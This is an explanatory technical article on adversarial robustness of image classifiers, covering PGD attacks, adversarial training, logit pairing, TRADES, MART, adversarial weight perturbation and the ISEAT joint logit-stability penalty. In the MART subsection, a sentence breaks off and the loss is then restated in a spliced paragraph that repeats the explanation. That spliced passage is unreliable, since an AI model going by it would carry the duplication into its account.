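# Logit stability under adversarial input and weight perturbations as a regularisation target

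## What are logits, adversarial training and loss landscapes?

Logit stability under adversarial input and weight perturbations is a training target for classifiers. A network's logits, which are its raw class scores, should hardly change when its input and weights both undergo small harmful shifts at the same time. The training loss includes a penalty that grows with the distance between the logits before and after the shifts, which is meant to make the classifier harder to fool. Li and Spratling (2023) proposed this penalty for image classifiers in *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing*, as one part of Instance-adaptive Smoothness Enhanced Adversarial Training (ISEAT).

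### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A neural network that sorts images into K classes ends in a layer that outputs one number per class. These K numbers are the logits, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The logits are usually written as f(x;θ), where x is the input image and θ is the network's weights, the parameters that training adjusts.

Logits can take any value, so a further function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. For logits z₁, …, z_K it gives class k the probability

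p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Training uses a loss to measure how wrong the network is on an image whose true class is y. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, which is near zero when the network gives the true class a probability near one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose a network has three classes (cat, dog and frog) and receives a photograph of a cat, first clean and then with an attacker's noise on it:

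| Input | Logits (cat, dog, frog) | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.0, 1.0, −1.0 | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 | 0.349 | cat |
| Attacked | 1.2, 1.6, −1.0 | 0.384, 0.573, 0.043 | 0.957 | dog |

The noise changes the cat logit by −0.8 and the dog logit by +0.6. The squared length of this change is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00, which is the quantity that logit stability regularisation penalises. The loss rises by about 0.61.

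Logits contain some information that the prediction does not use. Adding 5 to all three scores does not change the probabilities or the loss. Multiplying all three by 10 keeps the prediction the same but raises the probability of "cat" on the clean image above 0.9999. Croce and Hein (2020) show in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that this dependence on scale can mislead a test of robustness, as explained below. The squared distance between two logit vectors also includes any shift common to all the scores, so keeping logits stable is a stricter requirement than keeping probabilities stable.

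### Adversarial examples and how PGD finds them

An adversarial example is an input that is close to a correctly classified one but that the model classifies differently. Most work on images, including Li and Spratling's, measures closeness with the maximum norm, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to a perturbation budget ε. The usual budget is 8/255. Colour values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so each can change by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range, and a person will normally see no difference. An image in CIFAR-10, the standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so the attacker can change 3,072 values at once. The effects of these small changes add up when they all push the model towards an error.

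Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to find those pushes. It needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Move every component of δ by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
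4. Pull any component that has left the range from −ε to ε back to the nearest limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

Steps 2 to 4 together are

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ, y; θ)), −ε, ε).

Li and Spratling train on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of 2/255. If a pixel value's random start is +3/255 and its gradient stays positive, the first two steps move it to +5/255 and +7/255. The third would take it to +9/255, so it is clipped to the limit of +8/255. Ten steps are enough to cross the whole permitted range. The number in names such as PGD-10 and PGD-50 is the number of steps. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε.

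PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss inside the permitted region has many separate peaks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at different peaks of nearly the same height. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will seldom do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks may exist.

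### Adversarial training

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning process. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation that most raises a given network's loss. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD on every image against the current weights, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies treating the worst perturbation as fixed during the update. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, because the loss has kinks and the attacker finds only approximate maxima, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss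 still fell steadily.

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under one. Raising robust accuracy usually lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network design that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, so testing with a weak attack overstates how robust the network is.

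### AutoAttack

That weakness has misled many researchers. Croce and Hein found that plain PGD's fixed step size is often wrong for the network, and that its cross-entropy objective fails when logits are very large, because the probability of the true class rounds to one and the gradient rounds to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. In one published defence, the gradient vanished for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD far more effective. This is gradient masking, in which a defence blocks the attack's search for adversarial examples without removing them.

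Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One keeps the cross-entropy objective, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits, which does not change when the logits are shifted or rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients but searches differently. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and sends the network up to 5,000 trial images, so it can expose a defence that only hides its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They recommend it as a minimum test, and Li and Spratling use it for their main results.

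### Two landscapes, one loss function

The loss L(x, y; θ) depends on both the image x and the weights θ. The input loss landscape describes how the loss changes when the weights are fixed and the image varies, and the weight loss landscape describes how it changes when the weights vary instead. In both, the loss is the height, so a flat region is one where the loss changes little over a short distance.

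Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, compare how the loss changes with the input and with the weights. Adversarial training directly flattens the loss around each training image by lowering it at the worst nearby point, but it does not directly flatten the loss around the weights. A change to an input affects the loss on one image, whereas a change to the weights affects the loss on all images, so Wu and colleagues describe the worst cases as local and global respectively.

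To draw the weight loss landscape, Wu and colleagues shifted a trained network's weights by varying amounts along a random direction, used PGD to generate new adversarial examples at each position, and plotted the average adversarial loss. Earlier studies had reused adversarial examples made for the original network, which understates the loss because those examples were not optimised against the shifted network. Wu and colleagues also scaled each random direction to the size of the network's own weights. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) explains that a shift of one unit barely affects a network with large weights but may severely disrupt one with small weights, even if both compute the same function.

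Flattening one landscape need not flatten the other. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) argues that adversarial training sharpens the weight landscape of this simple linear classifier, and it cites an earlier experiment in which a robust network had a sharper weight landscape than an ordinary one. Wu and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with one another and found that those with flatter weight landscapes had a smaller gap between training and test robustness. The two findings are compatible, because adversarial training may sharpen the weight landscape relative to ordinary training while, among adversarially trained networks, the flatter ones may still be more robust on new images relative to their training robustness. If so, there is a reason to flatten the weight landscape separately.

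### Robust overfitting

The gap between training and test robustness is large, and it widens as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training reduces robust accuracy on new images, whereas longer ordinary training rarely harms performance on them. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), when the training schedule first cut the size of the weight updates. It dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, although the adversarial loss on the training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting, and also found drops of 6.6 points on SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers), 6.7 points on the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and 22.8 points on the much larger ImageNet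 with a budget of 4/255.

In a similar run by Wu and colleagues, a network had 84% robust accuracy on its training images and 43% on test images after 200 epochs. With ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy stays below ten percentage points.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues tried the classical penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation, and none of these alone did significantly better than early stopping. With early stopping, plain adversarial training also matched TRADES, a newer method then regarded as a clear advance. A later method therefore has to beat an early-stopped baseline to count as progress.

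However, Wu and colleagues point out that early stopping halts the network at about 60% robust accuracy on the training images, about 20 points below what a full run reaches. A method that let training continue without the later decline on test images could turn part of that difference into robustness on those images. ISEAT is intended to achieve this.

### Where the method comes from

A March 2023 preprint introduced ISEAT. Li and Spratling (2025) revised it for the journal *Pattern Recognition* with a new title, *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, and a new framing. Both versions start from the observation that adversarial training makes some training images very safe and leaves others more exposed. The preprint calls this "uneven vulnerability". The journal version calls it a "robust shortcut", a way for training to lower the total loss while leaving some images less protected,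 and links it to robust overfitting from the abstract onwards.

The journal version also makes more modest claims. The preprint's abstract claimed state-of-the-art robustness on CIFAR-10, at 59.32% without extra training data and 61.55% with it. A footnote excluded another group's 62.80% on the grounds that its training settings were too different for a fair comparison. The journal abstract claims that the method outperforms existing adversarial training methods but gives no record figures. Both versions have the same penalty and main CIFAR-10 results, and the journal version adds comparisons with newer methods and experiments on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

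### An attacker who changes inputs only

In all of this work, the attacker can alter the image but not the weights. Mądry and colleagues define the permitted attacks as a set of changes to the image, x, and the four attacks in AutoAttack also change only x.

The weight shift in Li and Spratling's penalty is a training device that they took over from Wu and colleagues. At each update the training procedure finds a small shift v that raises the adversarial loss, computes the gradient with the network's weights at θ + v, and then subtracts v again:

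θ ← (θ + v) − l · ∂L/∂θ − v,

where l is the learning rate, the size of the update. The subtraction keeps the shifts from piling up in the weights, and the finished network runs without any. The tests apply none either, so the reported robust accuracies do not measure resistance to damaged or altered weights. What needs explaining is why practice against a disturbance that never occurs in use should make a network harder to fool through its inputs, and how much it adds to practice against disturbed inputs alone.

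## What did earlier methods do with logits and with weights separately?

Li and Spratling's penalty combines two older ideas. In 2018 researchers began to penalise the changes in a network's logits when an attacker alters the image, and soon afterwards they began to penalise the changes in its probabilities. In 2020 Wu and colleagues began to shift the weights during adversarial training, with no penalty on the logits.

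### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

In adversarial training, a cat photograph and its attacked copy both carry the label "cat", but nothing in the loss ties the copy to that photograph more closely than to any other cat. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term that does. For a batch of m images they minimised

L_adv + λ · (1/m) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ) − f(xᵢ; θ)‖²,

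where L_adv is the loss of adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and λ sets the strength of the pairing term. For the cat photograph in the table of logits above, the pairing term is 1.00. The penalty constrains how far an attack can move the logits at the network's current weights.

Pairing raised robust accuracy from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN. Its larger gain on ImageNet drew attention. With a budget of 16/255, adversarial training alone reached 3.9% and pairing reached 27.9%. The ImageNet attacks took at most ten steps and were targeted, meaning that they pushed each image towards a particular wrong class.

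Kannan and colleagues also wanted to know how much of the benefit came from matching each image with its own attacked copy. They therefore paired the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, usually from different classes. To their surprise, this clean logit pairing also gave high robust accuracy on MNIST and SVHN. They suspected that it worked by keeping the logits small, and tested a penalty that does so directly, which they called logit squeezing:

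(λ/2) · ‖f(x; θ)‖².

Squeezing combined with random noise on the training images reached 86.4% on MNIST. Neither clean pairing nor squeezing requires an attack during training, so both need far less computation than adversarial training. However, squeezing limits only the size of the logits and does not compare a clean image with an attacked one. In the cat example, the squared length of the logit vector is 6.0 on the clean image and 5.0 on the attacked image, so the penalty is lower on the image that the network gets wrong.

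Adversarial logit pairing is also partly logit squeezing. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, pointed out that multiplying all of a network's logits by c multiplies the pairing term by c². Training can therefore always reduce the term by shrinking the logits. Halving every logit in the cat example cuts the squared distance from 1.00 to 0.25, but the network still classifies the attacked cat as a dog. Only the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the gap between the true class and the others widens, counteracts this shrinkage.

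In Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 experiments with an 18-layer network, pairing reduced the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding squeezing to ordinary adversarial training instead recovered slightly more than half of pairing's gain against a ten-step PGD attack. Adding squeezing on top of pairing lowered robust accuracy at every strength they tried. Much of the measured benefit of stable logits therefore came from making the logits small, at least against that attack.

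### Stronger attacks and gradient masking

*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) showed that the ImageNet result did not hold under a stronger attack. The accuracy of the models that Kannan and colleagues had released fell sharply when the number of PGD steps was raised from the default of 20 to 100. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy under targeted attack fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. The paired network took more steps to break than an undefended one, but with up to 1,000 steps the accuracy of both fell to near zero. Plots of the loss around test images showed that the attack was slower because the surface was sometimes bumpier, with a dip close to the original image.

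Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other, unreleased models. The tested model had also learned its labels from clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with training on attacked ones.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, filled this gap by training many versions on three datasets. They searched for the attack's most effective step size and number of steps, then ran it from many random starting points and counted an image as robust only if every attempt failed. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, first against PGD with its usual settings and then against their strongest PGD attack. "Half" adversarial training uses equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and "full" uses only attacked images.

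| Training method | MNIST, usual | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, usual | CIFAR-10, strongest | TinyImageNet, usual | TinyImageNet, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 0.7 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| Half adversarial training | 95.6 | 88.2 | 18.6 | 7.3 | 25.1 | 9.4 |
| Half, with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2 | 89.9 | 21.8 | 10.5 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
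| Full adversarial training | 95.2 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 | 25.5 | 16.3 |
| Full, with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6 | 85.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 | 25.4 | 16.5 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are low partly because the perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one. Clean pairing and squeezing lost almost all their apparent robustness on every dataset. Adversarial logit pairing did better, adding 1.7 to 4.1 points to half adversarial training under the strongest attack. When added to full adversarial training, it changed robust accuracy by −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues tested on 1,000 images, so the last two changes represent only three images and two images, respectively. Pairing seems to have helped mainly when the training loss included clean images, but they could not tell whether even that gain was real or came from a loss surface that was harder to search.

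Clean pairing and squeezing are thus further cases of gradient masking. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a defence can mask gradients by using operations with no usable gradient, adding randomness so that the gradient keeps changing, or chaining so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner built attacks for these cases and defeated seven of nine defences that one leading conference had accepted that year.

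Logit squeezing masks gradients even though its gradient exists and is correct at every point. The loss around an image has many local peaks, and an attack that climbs the gradient stops at the nearest one. For individual MNIST digits, Mosbach and colleagues recorded the loss that PGD reached from 10,000 starting points on a network trained with clean logit pairing. On some digits, only some starting points led to a loss above −log 0.1, or about 2.3. With ten classes, a loss that high guarantees an error, because the true class has a probability below 10% and some other class must have a higher one. PGD found these errors when it used larger steps and more restarts.

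Researchers often check for gradient masking with attacks that use no exact gradients, but one such attack is not enough. The squeezed MNIST network had 54.1% robust accuracy under SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss from many trial images, but 5.0% under the strongest PGD attack.

### Bounded logits and a 2026 variance penalty

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, examined why logits grow large. With ordinary labels, cross-entropy has no minimum at finite logits, because raising the true class's logit always reduces the loss further. Logit squeezing creates a finite optimum. If p_y is the probability of the true class, the best logit for that class is (1 − p_y)/λ, and the best logit for every other class k is −p_k/λ.

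Another way to keep logits small is to pass them through a function with a limited range just before the softmax. The obvious candidate is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, but it approaches its limits only as its input goes to infinity. Training therefore drives the inputs of tanh upwards without end, and Kanai and colleagues found that such networks were easy to fool when those inputs were large. They designed a function that peaks at a finite input:

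g(z) = 2[zσ(z) + σ(z) − zσ(z)²] − 1,

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It reaches its highest value, about 1.2, at an input of about 2.4. Multiplying it by a fixed constant sets the scale of the final logits. This puts a ceiling on how far an attack can move any logit, but a small movement can still change which logit is highest.

After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the 18-layer network had 0.3% robust accuracy under Square Attack, the gradient-free member of AutoAttack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Logit squeezing raised this to 20.1%, and the bounded function raised it to 31.7%. Kanai and colleagues concluded that constraining logits does more than hide gradients. The gains largely disappeared with adversarial training. There, the bounded function raised robust accuracy from 56.6% to 58.7% under SPSA but lowered it from 54.5% to 53.8% under Square Attack. They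 trained each of these networks only once per setting, so differences of this size may be due to chance. They also left open why small logits should improve robustness.

A more recent test shows how strongly the answer can depend on the attack. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, penalised the variance of the logits around their own mean,

(1/K) Σₖ (zₖ − z̄)²,

where z̄ is the average of the K logits. Unlike squeezing, this penalty does not change when all the logits rise or fall together. Zhang and colleagues did not use adversarial training. They fine-tuned an ordinary network while masking the parts of an image where large pixel values coincided with large gradients, then added the variance penalty together with a further term that compares predictions on two versions of the image. They attacked the networks with 20-step PGD and with AutoAttack's two improved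 versions of PGD. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, was:

| Network | Training | PGD-20 | Improved PGD, cross-entropy | Improved PGD, logit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Masking | 77.55 | 77.02 | 1.28 |
| ResNet-18 | Masking, variance penalty and comparison term | 62.71 | 36.92 | 43.29 |
| ViT-Tiny | Masking | 39.19 | 29.49 | 13.96 |
| ViT-Tiny | Masking, variance penalty and comparison term | 43.15 | 14.59 | 15.91 |
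| EfficientNet-B0 | Masking | 69.10 | 68.28 | 0.20 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Masking, variance penalty and comparison term | 48.48 | 21.89 | 28.36 |

With the additions, ResNet-18's accuracy rose 42 points under the logit-ratio attack and fell 40 under the improved cross-entropy attack. Zhang and colleagues added two new terms together, so the change cannot be credited to the variance penalty alone. An attacker can choose the most effective attack, so a network's robust accuracy is at most its lowest accuracy under any attack tested. By that measure, all three networks with the additions are less robust than the comparison versions that Zhang and colleagues trained with TRADES, the method described next.

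The results also show a sign of gradient masking. Accuracy on ResNet-18 is 62.71% under PGD-20 but 36.92% under the improved cross-entropy attack, which maximises the same loss with better-chosen steps. Zhang and colleagues state that their trained networks contain no mechanism for obfuscating gradients, but networks trained with logit squeezing had none either, and PGD still failed on their loss surface. The researchers present the experiments as tests of a theory and do not claim a complete defence.

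### TRADES and MART compare probabilities

Comparing probabilities instead of logits removes some of these problems. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, which splits the errors a network makes under attack into two parts. Natural error comes from clean images that the network already gets wrong, and boundary error comes from images that lie so close to a decision boundary that an attack can push them across. The TRADES loss has one term for each:

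−log p_y(x) + β · max over δ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)).

Here p(x) is the vector of probabilities for the clean image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₖ(x) log[pₖ(x)/pₖ(x + δ)], which is zero when p(x) and p(x + δ) are equal. The cross-entropy term trains the network to classify clean images correctly. The divergence term pushes the decision boundary away from the clean images, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

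For the cat example, the divergence is 0.216. If the attack also added 5 to every logit, the divergence would still be 0.216, but the squared distance between the logit vectors would rise from 1.00 to 74. The divergence is also nearly insensitive to changes among very confident predictions. An attack that cut the cat logit from 20 to 10, with the other two at zero, would produce a divergence of about 0.0001 and a squared logit distance of 100.

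It was unclear whether comparing logits or comparing probabilities works better. Kannan and colleagues found on MNIST that logit pairing consistently did better than a divergence penalty. They suggested that the divergence may suffer from vanishing gradients, or that keeping the average logit steady may help training even though the average doesn't affect the probabilities. Kanai and colleagues, by contrast, left logit pairing out of their comparisons because TRADES had outperformed it.

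Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, kept the divergence term but changed what surrounds it. Their method, MART, starts from an observation in the paper's abstract: an adversarial example is defined only for an image that the network classifies correctly when clean, yet training attacks every image. The MART loss is

"Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples" introduced MART, which regularises the model's outputs under input perturbations without perturbing its weights. For an input x with correct class y and an adversarial perturbation δ, its loss is −log p_y(x + δ) − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x + δ)) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) · (1 − p_y(x)), where p is the softmax of the logits and λ sets the strength of the regularisation. The first two terms raise the probability of the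 correct class on the perturbed input and lower that of the most likely wrong class. The third penalises differences between the clean and perturbed predictions, with more weight on examples where the model gives the correct class a low probability on the clean input.

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the attacked image. The second penalises the most probable wrong class, and is large when the network gives that class a high probability. The last factor gives the divergence more weight when the network gives the correct class a low probability on the clean image. On the cat photograph, the cross-entropy is 0.957 and the penalty on "dog" is 0.851. The divergence term adds only 0.064 when λ is 1, because the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.705 on the clean image.

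MART's ranking also depends on the attack. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues trained the same network, WideResNet-34-10, with each method on CIFAR-10. MART had the highest robust accuracy against PGD-20, at 58.56%, compared with 56.33% for TRADES and 56.10% for plain adversarial training. Against AutoAttack it had the lowest, at 51.10%, compared with 53.08% for TRADES and 52.60% for plain adversarial training. TRADES's lead of about half a point over plain adversarial training under AutoAttack fits the finding by Rice and colleagues that early stopping removes most of TRADES's apparent advantage.

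### How adversarial weight perturbation works

Pairing, squeezing, TRADES and MART all compute their penalties at the network's current weights. Wu and colleagues instead wanted the adversarial loss to stay low at nearby weights as well. Let ρ(θ) be the average adversarial loss over the training images. They added to it the rise in that loss when the weights move by v, and the original loss cancels:

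ρ(θ) + [ρ(θ + v) − ρ(θ)] = ρ(θ + v).

Minimising both the loss and its rise therefore amounts to minimising the loss at the shifted weights. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) chooses the shift that raises the loss most within a small region around θ. With its standard settings, each update of the network runs as follows:

1. Attack every image in the batch with ten steps of PGD against the unshifted weights.
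2. Compute the gradient g of the batch's average adversarial loss with respect to the weights.
3. Take one step up this gradient to get v. For each layer l, the step follows g_l/‖g_l‖ and is scaled to the size of that layer's weights, with the limit ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖.
4. Update the weights with the gradient at θ + v on the same attacked images, then subtract v, as in the update rule given earlier.

Wu and colleagues set γ to 0.005 for the large network, so a layer whose weights have a norm of 20 moves by at most 0.1. They made the limit relative to the norm of each layer's weights because typical weight sizes differ between layers. They scaled the random directions in their landscape plots for the same reason.

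Taking five or ten ascent steps gave almost the same robust accuracy as taking one. Alternating several times between attacking the images and shifting the weights improved it only slightly and took much more computation. The standard version lengthens training by about 8%.

The direction of the shift matters far more than its size. Wu and colleagues also tried random shifts, which did not noticeably flatten the weight loss landscape until γ, the size of the shift relative to the weights, reached 0.6. Even at γ = 1, the landscape was only about as flat as AWP made it at γ = 0.005, and by then the network had become so hard to train that robust accuracy fell.

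### What AWP achieved

Wu and colleagues reported robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, meaning the highest value at any point in training, and at the last one, after 200 epochs. These are their results for PreAct ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, against PGD-20 with a budget of 8/255, in per cent:

| Dataset | Training | Best | Last | Fall from best to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Adversarial training | 53.36 | 44.49 | 8.87 |
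| SVHN | With AWP | 59.12 | 55.87 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 52.79 | 44.44 | 8.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | With AWP | 55.39 | 54.73 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 27.22 | 20.82 | 6.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | With AWP | 30.71 | 30.28 | 0.43 |

The standard deviation over five runs was below 0.40 points. AWP removed most of the robust overfitting and also raised the best checkpoint by 2.6 to 5.8 points, which early stopping cannot do. The results were less consistent when Wu and colleagues capped the total length of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel value. On SVHN, robust accuracy then fell by 4.84 points from the best checkpoint to the last with AWP, and by only 1.84 with plain adversarial training, although AWP stayed ahead at both checkpoints.

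Under AutoAttack, which was designed to expose gradient masking, AWP still improved every method that Wu and colleagues tested, but the gain was smaller for plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, AWP raised the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training from 52.60% to 54.04%, TRADES from 53.08% to 56.17%, and MART from 51.10% to 54.23%. A method that trained on extra unlabelled images gained only 0.52 points, from 59.53% to 60.05%, and lost 1.44 points of clean accuracy.

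Stronger flattening did not always help. At γ = 0.02 the 18-layer network had the flattest weight landscape and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

### Robust Weight Perturbation shifts weights for low-loss images only

Yu, Han and colleagues investigated this drawback in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022). They trained networks with weight shifts from one-eighth to eight times the usual size. Small shifts improved the best checkpoint somewhat, while large ones made it considerably worse. They attribute the decline to limited capacity, since a network that uses capacity to withstand large weight shifts has less left to withstand attacks on images. In their view, AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting.

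To find out which images cause robust overfitting, Yu and colleagues grouped the attacked training images by their current loss and computed the weight shift from one group at a time. Using only images with a loss between 0 and 1 eliminated robust overfitting, while using only high-loss images did not prevent it and lowered robust accuracy. They concluded that robust overfitting comes from memorising easy attacked images. A weight shift interrupts the memorising by raising the loss on those images again. The network has not yet learned to classify high-loss images under attack, so a shift has no memorising to interrupt and only makes them harder to learn.

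Their method therefore adds a threshold, c_min, to AWP. When computing v, it counts only attacked images whose loss is at or below c_min. It repeats the ascent up to ten times, leaving out any image whose loss rises past the threshold, and stops early if no images remain. The weight update then uses the whole batch, evaluated at the shifted weights. Early in training, most losses are above the threshold, so the weights hardly shift.

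Yu and colleagues set c_min to 1.7 for the ten-class datasets, where giving every class equal probability would produce a loss of 2.3. An attacked image counts towards the shift if the network gives its true class a probability of about 18% or more. The method therefore excludes only the hardest images and includes some that the network has not yet mastered.

On CIFAR-10 with PreAct ResNet-18, Robust Weight Perturbation raised the best checkpoint's accuracy under PGD-20 from AWP's 55.54% to 58.55%, and the last checkpoint's from 54.64% to 58.01%. On the large network, it beat AWP by 4.30 points against PGD-20 (62.87% versus 58.57%) but by only 0.98 points against AutoAttack (54.61% versus 53.63%). Combined with TRADES, it gained 1.25 points against PGD-20 and 1.88 against AutoAttack. Clean accuracy rose by more than a point in both cases, which supports the claim that shifting weights for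 hard images is harmful.

### What each approach leaves unconstrained

Logit penalties and divergence penalties compare a clean image with its attacked copy at only one setting of the weights. A network can therefore have low penalties on its training images and still have a sharp weight loss landscape. Wu and colleagues found that TRADES and MART both flatten this landscape somewhat as a side effect, but adding adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) still raised the robust accuracy of each by about three points under AutoAttack.

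AWP applied to plain adversarial training keeps the loss on attacked images low at nearby weights, but no term compares the outputs for those images with the outputs for their clean originals, and cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and frog are 10, 0 and 0 on a clean cat photograph, and 20, 15 and −5 on the attacked copy at shifted weights. Cross-entropy is below 0.01 for both, but the squared distance between the two logit vectors is 350 and the lead of "cat" over "dog" has halved. Wu and colleagues' combination of AWP with TRADES adds a comparison of probabilities, but the divergence in this example is also below 0.01, so the combination still allows large changes in the logits when the network is confident.

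## How is the joint stability term defined and computed?

The joint stability term penalises such changes directly. For one image it is

‖f(x+δ; θ+v) − f(x; θ)‖²,

the squared distance between the logits for the attacked image at the shifted weights and the logits for the clean image at the network's actual weights. In the confident cat example above, this term is 350. Li and Spratling call it LSIW, for logit stability against input and weight perturbation. It contains no label, so it penalises movement of the logits whether or not the prediction is right.

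### The weight shift and the full loss

The two shifts come from adversarial training with AWP. PGD finds a separate δ for each image, while a single v serves the whole batch. For each layer l of the network,

v_l = γ · ‖θ_l‖ · g_l / ‖g_l‖,

where g_l is that layer's part of the gradient of the average cross-entropy on the attacked images. The preprint by Li and Spratling derives this from a more general search, which can take several steps and pulls v back whenever a layer's shift exceeds γ‖θ_l‖. A single step of size γ lands exactly on that limit, so the pull-back drops out of the formula.

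For a batch of m images, the full training loss is

(1/m) Σᵢ [ L(xᵢ+δᵢ, yᵢ; θ+v) + λ wᵢ ‖f(xᵢ+δᵢ; θ+v) − f(xᵢ; θ)‖² ].

The first part is the cross-entropy loss that AWP already uses. In the second part, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The weight wᵢ lies between 1/m and 1 and is larger for images whose loss rises most under the two shifts.

Suppose the attacked row in the first table of logits came from a network with shifted weights. Its cross-entropy is 0.957 and its squared logit distance is 1.00, so with λ = 0.1 and w = 1 the image contributes 1.057 to the loss. In the confident example, the penalty contributes 35 and the cross-entropy less than 0.01, so the penalty can dominate the loss on images with large logits.

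The ISEAT loss has no cross-entropy term for the clean image. TRADES trains the clean prediction on the label and pulls the attacked prediction towards the clean one. ISEAT instead trains the attacked prediction, computed at the shifted weights, on the label, and the clean logits are trained only through the penalty.

### Comparison with the input-only term and TRADES-AWP

If v is zero, the joint term becomes the input-only term,

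‖f(x+δ; θ) − f(x; θ)‖²,

which is the penalty that Kannan and colleagues used for adversarial logit pairing. Wu and colleagues had already combined a comparison of outputs with a weight shift by applying AWP to TRADES. In that combination, TRADES-AWP, both images go through the shifted network. With squared logit distance in place of the divergence, its comparison term is

‖f(x+δ; θ+v) − f(x; θ+v)‖².

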